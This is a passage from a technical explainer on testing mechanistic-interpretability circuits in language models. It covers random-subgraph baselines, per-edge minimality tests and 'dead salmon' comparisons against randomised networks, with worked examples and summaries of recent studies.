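Shi and colleagues drew random circuits of the candidate's size from either the candidate's complement or the whole model. All four candidates passed the comparison with circuits from the complement, which is easier because those circuits contain none of the edges that the researchers claim are important. When the random circuits came from the whole model, induction, IOI and greater-than passed, but docstring did not. Removing it was not reliably worse than removing an equally large random part of the model.

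Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits until they covered the whole model. Surprisingly, for IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the candidate circuit alone. This happened only under resample ablation. Under zero ablation, the effect of removing the candidate stood out less as the random circuits grew, as one would expect.

The anomaly can occur because faithfulness is a distance from the model's score, and losing all the information does not produce the greatest possible distance. Suppose GPT-2 small puts "Mary" 3.5 logits above "John". If the experimenter replaces every edge's value with the one from a sentence about other people, the output carries no information about Mary or John, so the difference between their logits should be near zero. The squared distance is then 3.5², or about 12. Now suppose the experimenter knocks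 out only the candidate, which removes less, and the remaining components put "John" 1 logit ahead. The squared distance is then 4.5², or about 20.

A high knockout score can therefore mean that the removal pushed the output in the wrong direction, rather than that it removed more of what the model needs. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout scores alone are not enough to judge a circuit, especially under resample ablation. The same effect may have helped the IOI and greater-than circuits pass this test, which makes their passes weaker evidence.

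One remedy is to cap the distance. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, do this with a measure they call normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF(C) = 1 − min( |L(M(q)) − L(C(q))| / |L(M(q)) − L(M(q′))|, 1 )

Here q is a prompt, q′ is its corrupted version, and L is the score of the output. An NDF of 1 means the circuit's score equals the model's. An NDF of 0 means the circuit's score on q is at least as far from the model's score on q as the model's score on q′ is. Knocking out the whole model under resample ablation always gives 0, and no partial knockout can give less.

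The cap removes the anomaly but doesn't make knockouts a good test of a circuit. Wu and Barez measured the complements of circuits from several search methods, some much better than others. The complements all scored about as low as random circuits, even when the circuit removed had reproduced the model badly. Damage from removing a circuit therefore didn't show that the circuit was good.

### Ways to draw a random circuit

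A random circuit should resemble the candidate in every respect except the one under test. It should at least have the same number of edges, but matching only that can produce a very weak baseline. If a researcher picks 100 of GPT-2 small's 11,611 edges uniformly at random, the chance that they include a complete path from input to output is at most about 3%. Under resample ablation, a set without such a path gives exactly the same output as an empty circuit, so to outperform it, the candidate only needs to pass some information from the input to the output.

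The random walks of Shi and colleagues guarantee complete paths but heavily favour some edges. If the walk is equally likely to continue along each available edge, half of the sampled paths through GPT-2 small end with the edge from the last MLP to the output, because every earlier component connects to both the last MLP and the output. An edge from a particular first-layer head to a particular head in a later layer appears in only about one path in 23,000. Small random circuits built this way therefore consist largely of edges near the output. A candidate circuit that relies on early heads differs from these random circuits in the layers it uses as well as in its particular edges, and either difference could explain why it scores better.

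Matching by layer removes this ambiguity. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) compares every set of attention heads it names with a random set of the same size from the same layers. The paper studies how a model uses examples in its prompt, such as sentences labelled "foo" or "bar", to label a new sentence. It measures the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, removing 24 heads that work against the most recent label raised the margin by 1.39, while removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. Many late heads in this model suppress the right answer, so a random set from earlier layers could have given a different baseline.

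A comparison with random sets is also useful when no single component has a large effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed 288 heads one at a time, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12. On new prompts, removing the 24 heads that seemed to suppress the answer most raised the margin by 1.90, while removing 24 random heads raised it by only 0.12. The large joint effect therefore did not come merely from removing 24 heads at once.

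### Cases where random sets do as well

Random baselines have been most informative when the candidate circuit failed to beat them. Wu and Barez look for query circuits, which explain a model's answer to one prompt instead of a whole task. They score each edge using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates from gradients how much the output would change if that edge carried its corrupted value. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges.

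They tried this method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 386,713 edges, using 152 astronomy questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The resulting circuits beat random edges only once they had about 100,000 edges, about a quarter of the total. Either the model needs that many edges to answer such questions, or the search picked the wrong ones.

To find out, Wu and Barez had another language model rephrase each question nine times. They built one circuit from each version and kept the circuit that best reproduced the model's answer to the original question. With only 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, these circuits reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU questions, which suggests that the problem was in the search.

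Keeping the best of ten circuits would improve almost any method, so random circuits should be selected the same way. Wu and Barez did this by drawing ten random circuits per question and keeping the best. Up to about 50,000 edges, the best random circuits had an NDF of only about 0.2, so the small circuits' NDF of 0.6 is convincing. But between about 50,000 and 200,000 edges, the best random circuits beat the circuit that EAP-IG built from the original question alone.

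Wu and Barez suggest that larger random circuits are more likely to include all the critical edges. This can't be the main reason at the lower end of the range unless very few edges are critical. If just five edges were critical, a random set of 50,000 edges would include all five about once in 28,000 draws. A more likely reason is that random circuits vary in their output, and among ten of them, one often comes close by luck to the model's score on a single question.

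In their results, random circuits averaged an NDF of 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, rather than 0, because even on a corrupted question the model is more likely to choose some answer letters than others. A circuit with an NDF of 0.2 has therefore recovered little or nothing. On a few questions, this bias toward certain letters brings a random circuit close to the model's score.

In one case from Gao and Gao, the ablation was at fault. They kept 67 named heads of Qwen3-4B at the position where the model gives its answer and replaced the output of every other head there. One version used averages over ordinary text as replacements. Another used outputs from a different prompt with the same two labels, and by then the named set had grown to 79 heads. The table shows the margins, calculated from the reported changes where necessary.

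| Replacement values | Labels | Whole model | Named heads | Random heads | No heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over ordinary text | Rare words | 1.13 | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Averages over ordinary text | Symbols | 0.55 | −0.88 | −0.79 | −0.81 |
| Another prompt with the same labels | Rare words | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Another prompt with the same labels | Symbols | 0.55 | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

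When the ablation used averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. All three did equally badly, which suggests a problem with the ablation rather than the circuit. Without the random set, a reader might have concluded that the circuit was wrong. Gao and Gao explain that replacing about a thousand heads with such distant values gives the model's later layers inputs they have never received before, so the test can no longer distinguish good sets from bad ones. When the ablation used values from a matching prompt, the named heads kept about half of the margin or more, and the random heads did little or no better than no heads.

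The prompts used to calculate the replacement values must have matching label pairs. Gao and Gao mixed different label pairs in an early version of the experiment, and they report that this can shift the results by up to 1 in either direction. The named heads in the table lead the random heads by at most 0.51, so such an error could create or hide the whole advantage.

The comparison also depends on whether a circuit should do the task well or match the model. Gao and Gao added heads that matter for meaningful labels, which gave a set of 189. On its own, this set exceeded the whole model's margin by 0.89 for symbols and 1.26 for rare words, while a random set fell short by 0.64 and 0.98. The 189 heads are clearly better at the task, but the random heads are closer to the model's average margin. Gao and Gao count the result in the circuit's favour and attribute the excess to the removal of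 heads that suppress the answer. However, closeness to the model is the better standard for a claim about how the model works, and the random set would do better by that standard.

These comparisons show large differences, but they are not significance tests in the sense of Shi and colleagues. For each comparison, Gao and Gao report the result of one random set. Their confidence intervals measure variation between prompts, not between random sets.

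### Cases where random sets recover nothing

When random circuits do very badly, comparing a circuit with them adds little information beyond the circuit's own score. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. They measured how much the model prefers, on average, several hundred nouns for people to a similar number of nouns for things. Their faithfulness score is how much of the difference in this preference between the two sentences the circuit recovers, as a share of the full model's difference.

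In each of four models, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit that recovers at least 85% of this difference, and compared it with random edge sets of the same size. The circuits recovered 87.6 percentage points more than the random sets in GPT-2 small, 93.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, 87.9 in Gemma 3 4B and 85.6 in Qwen 3 4B. The circuits' own scores range from 86% to 92%, so the random sets recovered essentially nothing, even in GPT-2 small, where they contained more than a tenth of the edges. The comparison rules out that any set of this size would work, but it is little evidence of whether the search found the right edges.

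Punzo and colleagues also used a harder control, made up of other edges that ranked highly in the search. They removed the 20 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores and measured how much of the behaviour remained, then did the same with 100 random sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200 and with blocks of neighbouring ranks such as 21 to 40. Removing the top 20 left at most 6% of the behaviour in any model, while the most damaging alternative left between 58% and 74%. The top edges therefore matter far more than those just below them, which a comparison with arbitrary edges could not have shown.

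Even this control can't show that the top edges are specific to animacy. One of the most important edges runs from the input to the first MLP, which processes each word before most other components use it. Replacing the value on this edge partly swaps the verb of one sentence for the verb of the other. This would probably disrupt any behaviour that depends on the verb, whether or not it involves animacy. Removing the same edges while the model performs an unrelated task with the same sentences would help to determine whether they are specific to animacy.

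### A low bar

Random baselines are becoming a standard part of circuit research. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software for finding and checking circuits, which includes matched baselines. The table lists the models that the studies above used for such comparisons.

| Study | Models | Random opponents |
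|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and two smaller Transformers | Paths from input to output, in various total sizes |
| Wu and Barez | GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B | Edge sets of the same size |
| Punzo and colleagues | GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters | Edge sets of the same size, and sets of highly ranked edges |
| Gao and Gao | Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters | Head sets of the same size from the same layers |

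Wu and Barez also searched for circuits in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but for that model they compared their method only with other ways of using EAP-IG. The evidence from random subgraphs therefore covers only models with up to about 4 billion parameters.

This test is easy to pass, mainly because researchers find a candidate circuit by looking for edges that affect the output, whereas random circuits are drawn without any search. Almost any method that responds to the model's behaviour should do better than chance. Even a tiny p-value is therefore evidence only against the hypothesis that the search was no better than drawing edges at random, which few people would have believed.

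The test is also poor at detecting errors in a candidate circuit. A circuit that lacks a quarter of the true edges, or that contains many useless ones, may still be far more faithful than random circuits, most of which contain only fragments of the mechanism. GPT-2 small has about 10²⁴⁸ possible sets of 100 edges, so even if a circuit beats 90% of them, about 10²⁴⁷ could do as well or better. Several quite different circuits can also pass. In one experiment, 75 different circuits all beat 100 random edge sets.

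A stricter test compares the circuit with sets that someone might reasonably have proposed instead. Gao and Gao identified 16 heads that detect whether a label has occurred before, and measured how strongly the model's internal state signals such a repetition. Removing these heads lowered the signal from 18.3 to −0.3, while removing 16 random heads changed it by at most 0.7. Removing the 16 heads that score highest as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and are an obvious alternative explanation, changed it by 4.2. The identified heads still have a clearly larger effect, but the induction heads' effect is at least six times that of the random heads.

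## Testing whether every edge is needed

A circuit can outperform nearly all random subgraphs and still contain edges that contribute nothing. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual check for such edges, in which researchers ablate random components of the circuit and look for a significant change in behaviour. A few important components can produce that change even if many others are useless. The minimality test of Shi and colleagues examines each edge separately and compares its effect with the effects of edges that should have none.

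### How the test works

The experimenter removes one edge e from the circuit C and measures the average change in the circuit's score:

δ(e, C) = E[ |s(C(x), y) − s(C₋ₑ(x), y)| ]

Here C₋ₑ is the circuit without e. Because increases and decreases do not cancel, an edge can have a large δ whether it helps or hurts the task.

Removing almost any edge shifts the score a little, so the experimenter needs to know how large a shift comes from removing a useless one. This can't be measured on the candidate circuit, because nobody knows yet which of its edges are useless. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from input to output, with at least one edge that the candidate lacks. They call the result an inflated circuit and assume that the candidate did not need the extra path. They then remove one of the new edges at random and record its δ. Repeating this with new random paths gives the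 reference distribution.

The null hypothesis is that the candidate's edge e\* matters more than 90% of these added edges:

H₀: P( δ(e\*, C\*) > δ(eᴵ, Cᴵ) ) > q\*, with q\* = 0.9

Cᴵ is an inflated circuit, and eᴵ is the added edge that the experimenter removes from it. If e\* beats w of n added edges, the p-value is the probability of w or fewer wins if the true win rate were 0.9. A low p-value means that e\* is probably unnecessary.

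A circuit with m edges needs m tests, and with many tests, some needed edges could fail by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level of 0.05 by m, which keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below 0.05. The circuit fails if any edge has a p-value below 0.05/m.

The table shows a toy circuit with four edges and 20 added edges. The effects and win counts are invented, and the p-values are calculated from the win counts. The corrected significance level is 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

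| Edge | δ | Added edges beaten | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.40 | 20 of 20 | 1.000 | Passes |
| b | 0.35 | 18 of 20 | 0.608 | Passes |
| c | 0.06 | 15 of 20 | 0.043 | Passes |
| d | 0.01 | 6 of 20 | < 0.001 | Unnecessary |

The circuit fails only because of edge d. Edge c passes because of the correction, but it would have failed if the experimenter had tested it on its own.

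### Results for the six circuits

Shi and colleagues sampled 10,000 added edges for each of the IOI and greater-than circuits and 1,000 for each of the others. Only the IOI and greater-than circuits clearly failed.

To see how many of a circuit's edges were unnecessary, they removed the edges one after another, starting with the smallest δ, and tracked faithfulness. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit and 20% in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

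Part of this surplus comes from the way researchers converted the circuits into edges. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as groups of attention heads. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) turned it into 1,041 edges by joining every head in one group to every head in each connected group, and by adding all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. A similar procedure gave the greater-than circuit 262 edges. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges, so failing the minimality test is weak evidence that the original researchers chose the wrong heads.

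The faithfulness of the IOI circuit does not fall steadily as edges are removed. Shi and colleagues cite the heads that lower the right answer's logit as an example of the complexity behind this. Wang and colleagues found that, with one of the two main heads of this kind already removed, removing the other raised the circuit's logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. Cutting an edge that such a head relies on can therefore offset the damage from an earlier cut. Ranking edges by δ can't predict this because δ has no sign. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that selecting edges only by the size of their effect often gives circuits that misrepresent the model.

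The docstring circuit passes in the main table but not in the appendix. The main text says a small subset of its edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness, whereas the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones. Since the circuit has 37 edges, at least 19 would be indistinguishable from useless edges, and the circuit fails the test if even one is.

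Shi and colleagues attribute the removable edges to the small effects of the added edges, which are all close to zero in this model. An edge that does very little can still have a larger effect than almost all of them. This would explain how a circuit could pass the test and still contain removable edges, but it would not explain the count in the appendix, so the docstring result remains unresolved. Even passing would not make it a good circuit. Conmy and colleagues measured an average logit difference of −1.6 for the 37 edges, against 0.48 for the whole model, so on average the circuit favors a wrong variable name over the correct one.

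### Evidence that an edge matters

As in the equivalence test, the circuit passes when the evidence against it is weak. The Bonferroni correction makes passing easier still, because its stricter significance level makes it harder to show that any particular edge is unnecessary. For example, an edge that truly beats 80% of added edges falls short of the required 90%. With 100 added edges, it would pass about 13% of the time if tested alone, but about 81% of the time if tested as one of 1,041 edges.

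Shi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by drawing 10,000 added edges. With that many, an edge tested alone fails if it beats fewer than about 89.5% of them, and an edge in a circuit of 1,041 edges fails if it beats fewer than about 88.8%. Researchers who draw fewer could use a less conservative correction, such as false discovery rate control.

The test has other weaknesses that adding more edges doesn't fix. An edge passes if it lands in the top tenth of the added edges' distribution, so a useless edge that behaves just like them has a 10% chance of passing. A circuit with a single useless edge may therefore pass, although one with many will almost certainly fail.

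The p-value also does not reflect the uncertainty in δ, which is an average over a limited number of inputs. Conmy and colleagues, whose experimental configuration Shi and colleagues adopted, used only 50 IOI sentences, all from one template. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies strongly between inputs. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the measurement on random resamples of the data. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* describes using it to discard edges whose effects change sign between resamples.

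The assumption that the added paths are useless can also be wrong. The IOI circuit lacks some components that the model uses, according to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, and some random paths will run through those components. Removing an edge from such a path has a real effect, so the candidate circuit's own edges must have larger effects to pass the test. A circuit could then fail on minimality partly because it is incomplete.

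Exchanging the hypotheses would require evidence that each edge is needed. The null hypothesis would be that the edge is useless, with an effect drawn from the same distribution as those of the added edges. If k of n added edges have at least as large an effect, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). In the toy case, only edge a would pass at the 0.05 level, with a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Edge b, with a p-value of 3/21, would need more evidence. The researcher would call a circuit minimal only if every edge passed. This claim needs no Bonferroni correction, because a single useless edge makes it false and any useless edge has at most a 5% chance of passing. Since every edge must pass, larger circuits would be harder to call minimal, not easier.

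### Edges that stand in for each other

Removing one edge at a time can give wrong results when edges interact. The next table gives invented scores for two circuits, each with a pair of edges, a and b.

| Circuit | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either edge is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The edges' effects cancel | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In the first circuit, each edge has a δ of zero and looks unnecessary, yet removing both destroys the behaviour. In the second, each edge has a δ of 1 and looks important, but the circuit scores the same with both removed.

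The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a real example of the first kind. Removing a backup head may change very little while the usual name-copying heads are intact.

Whether a redundant edge belongs in the circuit depends on the researcher's aim. A researcher who wants everything the model uses should keep both edges, but one of them should go if the aim is to find the smallest subgraph that does the task. A network may contain several distinct subgraphs that suffice. Shi and colleagues' strict tests require a circuit to be as small as possible and to leave nothing relevant outside it. No circuit can meet both requirements in a network like the first one in the table, because a circuit with both edges isn't minimal, and a circuit with only one leaves the other in the complement, which can still do the task.

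Their removal experiment partly protects against this error, because edges stay removed. If the first half of the greater-than edges to be removed had included both members of an important redundant pair, faithfulness should have worsened when the second was removed.

Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion accounts for redundancy by requiring only that a component matter after some set K of other components is removed. In the first circuit, edge a meets this criterion because removing it after b lowers the score from 3 to 0. For most heads in the IOI circuit, K consisted of other heads from the same group. For example, after two of the three heads that detect repeated names were removed, removing the third lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Two of the backup heads had much smaller effects. Removing either one lowered the difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after the other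 name-copying heads and the heads that work against the right answer were removed.

Shi and colleagues object that this criterion requires enumerating circuits exhaustively and has no reference distribution. The first objection is only partly right, because a single suitable set K is enough to show that a head matters. Only proving that a head is useless would require checking all 33 million subsets of the other 25 heads. The second objection is stronger, because a researcher who can choose K freely may well find a set for which even an irrelevant head changes the score by 1%, the smallest effect in the IOI circuit.

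The two methods could be combined. For each circuit edge, a researcher would search for the set K that gives the edge its largest effect, then run the same search for edges from random added paths. Even if K were restricted to single edges, the researcher would have to test 541,320 pairs of edges in the IOI circuit, which would take several days on one graphics card with Shi and colleagues' software.

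### Setting the threshold of a circuit search

Automated searches also have to decide which edges to keep. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole model and works back from the output. It removes each edge in turn and calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the remaining graph's next-token probabilities differ from the whole model's. If the removal raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge out. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

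ACDC treats redundant edges differently from the minimality test because it measures each edge with the earlier removals still in place. It discards the first of two redundant edges and keeps the second, which has become essential. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy Transformer with two heads, either of which was enough on its own. The search order determines which of the two edges the circuit keeps. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead uses gradient descent to adjust a mask over all the edges together.

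Measuring again after each removal may be worth the extra computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG, which does not remeasure. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits retained 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size retained 2% to 15%. Interactions between edges may not be the only cause of this gap, because EAP-IG also relies on approximate gradients.

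The threshold τ greatly affects which circuit ACDC finds. With τ at 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues found a circuit for IOI with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named. With τ at 0.00398, the circuit had 443 edges. It included heads that work against the right answer, which the smaller circuit lacked, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Researchers usually try a range of thresholds and weigh circuit size against faithfulness, as Bayat Makou and colleagues still did in 2026.

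Shi and colleagues suggest that their minimality test could set the threshold instead, so that an edge would stay if its effect were reliably larger than those of most added edges. They did not run such a search. The test measures changes in the task score in either direction, and when Conmy and colleagues tried a similar criterion in ACDC, it recovered the IOI circuit much less well than KL divergence did. The search would therefore have to measure the added edges' effects in KL divergence too.

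The test also needs a finished circuit to inflate, whereas ACDC starts without one. A researcher could run ACDC with a provisional threshold, add random paths to the resulting circuit, and use the 90th percentile of the effects of the edges in those paths as the next threshold. They could repeat this until the circuit stops changing. The 90th percentile would still be an arbitrary choice, but it would have the same meaning for every task and model, unlike a raw value of τ.

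## Running the same method on randomised networks

The comparisons so far all use one trained network, so they can't show whether the search would have found an equally convincing circuit in a network that never learned the task. To test this, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Anything the method finds there must come from the architecture, the input data or the method itself.

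### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain where activity was significantly related to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. At a significance level of 0.05, about 50 of every 1,000 voxels pass by chance.

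*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. It demonstrates this with BERT, a 2018 language model, given random weights so that the network has learned nothing. The input is 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. At every layer, the experimenters averaged the network's internal representations over the words of each sentence. They correlated the main directions of variation in these averages with the labels, and some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A probe trained to predict the labels from the averages also did better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

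A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, which are individually weak and come from testing many directions in many layers. It would not remove the probe's success, because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. The same word always enters as the same random vector, so a sentence with "awful" in it still produces different activations from one with "wonderful". The probe's success shows that this information is present in the activations, but not that the network worked out the sentiment.

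### The test

To rule out this mistake, the paper proposes a test that works for any interpretability method. The researcher chooses a score T for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, with higher values for a better fit. They run the method on the trained network to get T, then on B randomised networks to get T₁ to T_B. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

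If the trained network were no different from the randomised ones, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks. With 20 randomised networks, a trained network that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If one of the 20 does as well, the p-value rises to 0.095. With 100 randomised networks, up to four can do as well and the p-value is still below 0.05. Using more networks increases the power of the test, but the probability of a false positive is at most 5% however many are used.

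At a significance level of 0.05, up to one dead salmon in 20 will still pass a test that randomises all the weights, so the paper's claim that none can remain is too strong.

This comparison is fairer to the null hypothesis than one with random subgraphs, because the method runs in full on each randomised network and can fit chance patterns there, just as it can in the trained network.

### Three probing results

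The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. The sentiment task now uses 1,000 sentences. The part-of-speech task uses 500 sentences, and the probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. In the third task, the probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model.

| Task | Randomised part | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
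|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Whole network | Every layer far above guessing | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Whole network | Above always choosing the commonest label | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location, Pythia-160m | Everything except the word embeddings | Far above guessing, even before the first layer | Final layers significantly better |

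No layer was significant for sentiment, so at least five of the 100 random networks must have matched the trained one at each layer. A researcher who had compared the probe only with guessing would have reported a large effect in every layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a retained null hypothesis is weak evidence of no effect, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

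The number of random networks also limits how many layers a researcher can test. BERT has 12, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.0042 for each. Reaching that takes at least 239 random networks, and 100 can't produce a p-value below 0.0099.

In the location task, the score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The embeddings alone, which represent each word before any layer has processed it, give an R² of about 0.45. This falls to about 0.38 after the embeddings pass through randomised layers. By the final layers, the trained model scores about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. This test alone does not support the paper's conclusion that the model learns to represent space beyond what its embeddings contain, because random layers destroy some of the information. A model whose layers passed the embeddings along unchanged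 would keep an R² of 0.45 and also score higher than the randomised networks. Showing that the layers add something would also require the final layers to score higher than the embeddings.

### Less drastic ways to randomise

Randomising every weight destroys everything the network has learned, including grammar and word meanings, so beating this null shows only that training mattered in some way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls that destroy less of what was learned. The table gives the question each can be used to answer.

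| Null | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Layers random, embeddings kept | Learned word representations | Do the layers contribute anything? |
| One block of layers reinitialised | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Representations rotated at random | Distances and angles between representations | Does the result depend on particular directions, such as single neurons? |
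| Labels shuffled | The whole network | Is the link between the internal state and the label stronger than chance? |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the network had learned by then | Was the result there before the network learned the behaviour? |

Some of these nulls are useless for some methods. A random rotation can't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match. The same rotation could greatly disrupt a circuit, since later heads could no longer read what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. A shuffled-label test would not have ruled out the random BERT result, because that probe predicts sentiment better than chance and would pass.

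Most of these nulls take little compute. A random rotation or a reinitialised block needs no retraining and at most one extra pass through the network, according to the paper, so they are practical even for large models.

### Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers used randomised networks to test saliency maps well before they studied circuits in language models. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that seem to matter most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some maps still look plausible after the network's weights have been randomised. A map that looks the same after randomisation can't be explaining what the network learned.

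For probes, Hewitt and Liang proposed a related check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They kept the network and randomised the task by giving each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label. A probe that learns these labels nearly as well as real parts of speech can memorise words, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network. This control tests whether the probe is too flexible, while running the probe on a randomised network shows how much information was already in the input.

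The most detailed study of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that re-express a model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers often score these features by asking a language model to describe each one from examples, then testing how well the description predicts where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest. A control in which every occurrence of a word received fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the scores depend on consistent input, though not necessarily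 on training.

Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature responds to one particular token or to many. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, features mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The usual score did not reflect this difference because a feature that fires on only one token is very easy to describe.

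The results also depended on how the weights were randomised. One version drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and another used Pythia's weights from before training. The version with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. A null that doesn't account for this change is easier to reject.

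Other measures separate trained from random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for concepts in a model's own dimensions, without an SAE. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 when trained and 0.61 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.76 and 0.60, and Mistral 7B scored 0.84 and 0.68. Of 175 concepts, the search found none in the random Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in the random Mistral model. These gaps are large, but the paper used only one random network per model. With B = 1, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, and the results alone can't show how much random networks vary.

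### Nothing to preserve

Circuit faithfulness is harder to compare between trained and random networks than probe accuracy is. A probe predicts a label that exists independently of the network, so its accuracy means the same thing in a random network. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit preserves the network's own behaviour, and a random network has no such behaviour to preserve. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a score that measures how much of a model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real internal state. They conclude that the score makes sense only for the trained model, because a random network predicts very badly with or without the replacement.

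The next table illustrates the problem with invented logit differences for circuits on the IOI task. The share recovered is the circuit's improvement over an empty circuit, divided by the whole network's improvement over the same empty circuit.

| | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.50 | 0.02 |
| Empty circuit (every edge ablated) | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Circuit found by the search | 3.00 | 0.05 |
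| Distance from its own network | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Share recovered | 86% | 400% |
| Distance from the trained network | 0.50 | 3.45 |

The random network's circuit looks much better when scored by its distance from its own network. Even the empty circuit is only 0.01 away from the whole random network, because that network has almost no task performance to lose. Hardly any circuit from a trained model could pass the test under this score.

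The share recovered is no better, because it divides by a difference of only 0.01. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.00 instead of 0.05 would have recovered −100% instead of 400%. If the random network gave the same logit difference on both sentences, the share would be undefined. Scores based on KL divergence can have the same problem. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, scales its score so that a perfect match gets 1 and the empty circuit gets 0. This scale fails if the empty circuit already matches the network, because that circuit would have to score both 0 and 1.

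Random networks don't always respond this weakly. If the random weights are as large as the trained ones, the output may depend strongly, though arbitrarily, on the input. The share recovered is then well defined, but the test measures whether a few edges can reproduce an arbitrary function as well as a learned one. This tests how concentrated the computation is, and it provides little evidence about whether the search can produce a spurious circuit for a particular behaviour.

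The last row of the table avoids these problems by measuring both circuits against the trained network. This tests whether the search can build the behaviour out of a network that lacks it. A search with enough parts to choose from can do this. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a large image classifier with random weights contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a smaller trained classifier. The search chose which weights to keep without changing their values. Circuit searches have far fewer parts to choose from, since they select whole edges between components instead of individual weights, but they could also build behaviour that the network lacks.

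### Circuit discovery on reset networks

Conmy and colleagues used this approach to check ACDC and two other search methods. They made "reset networks" by permuting parts of the query, key and value matrices in each layer, along with the MLP biases. This disrupts what the network does but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between the intact trained network's output and the circuit's output in the reset network.

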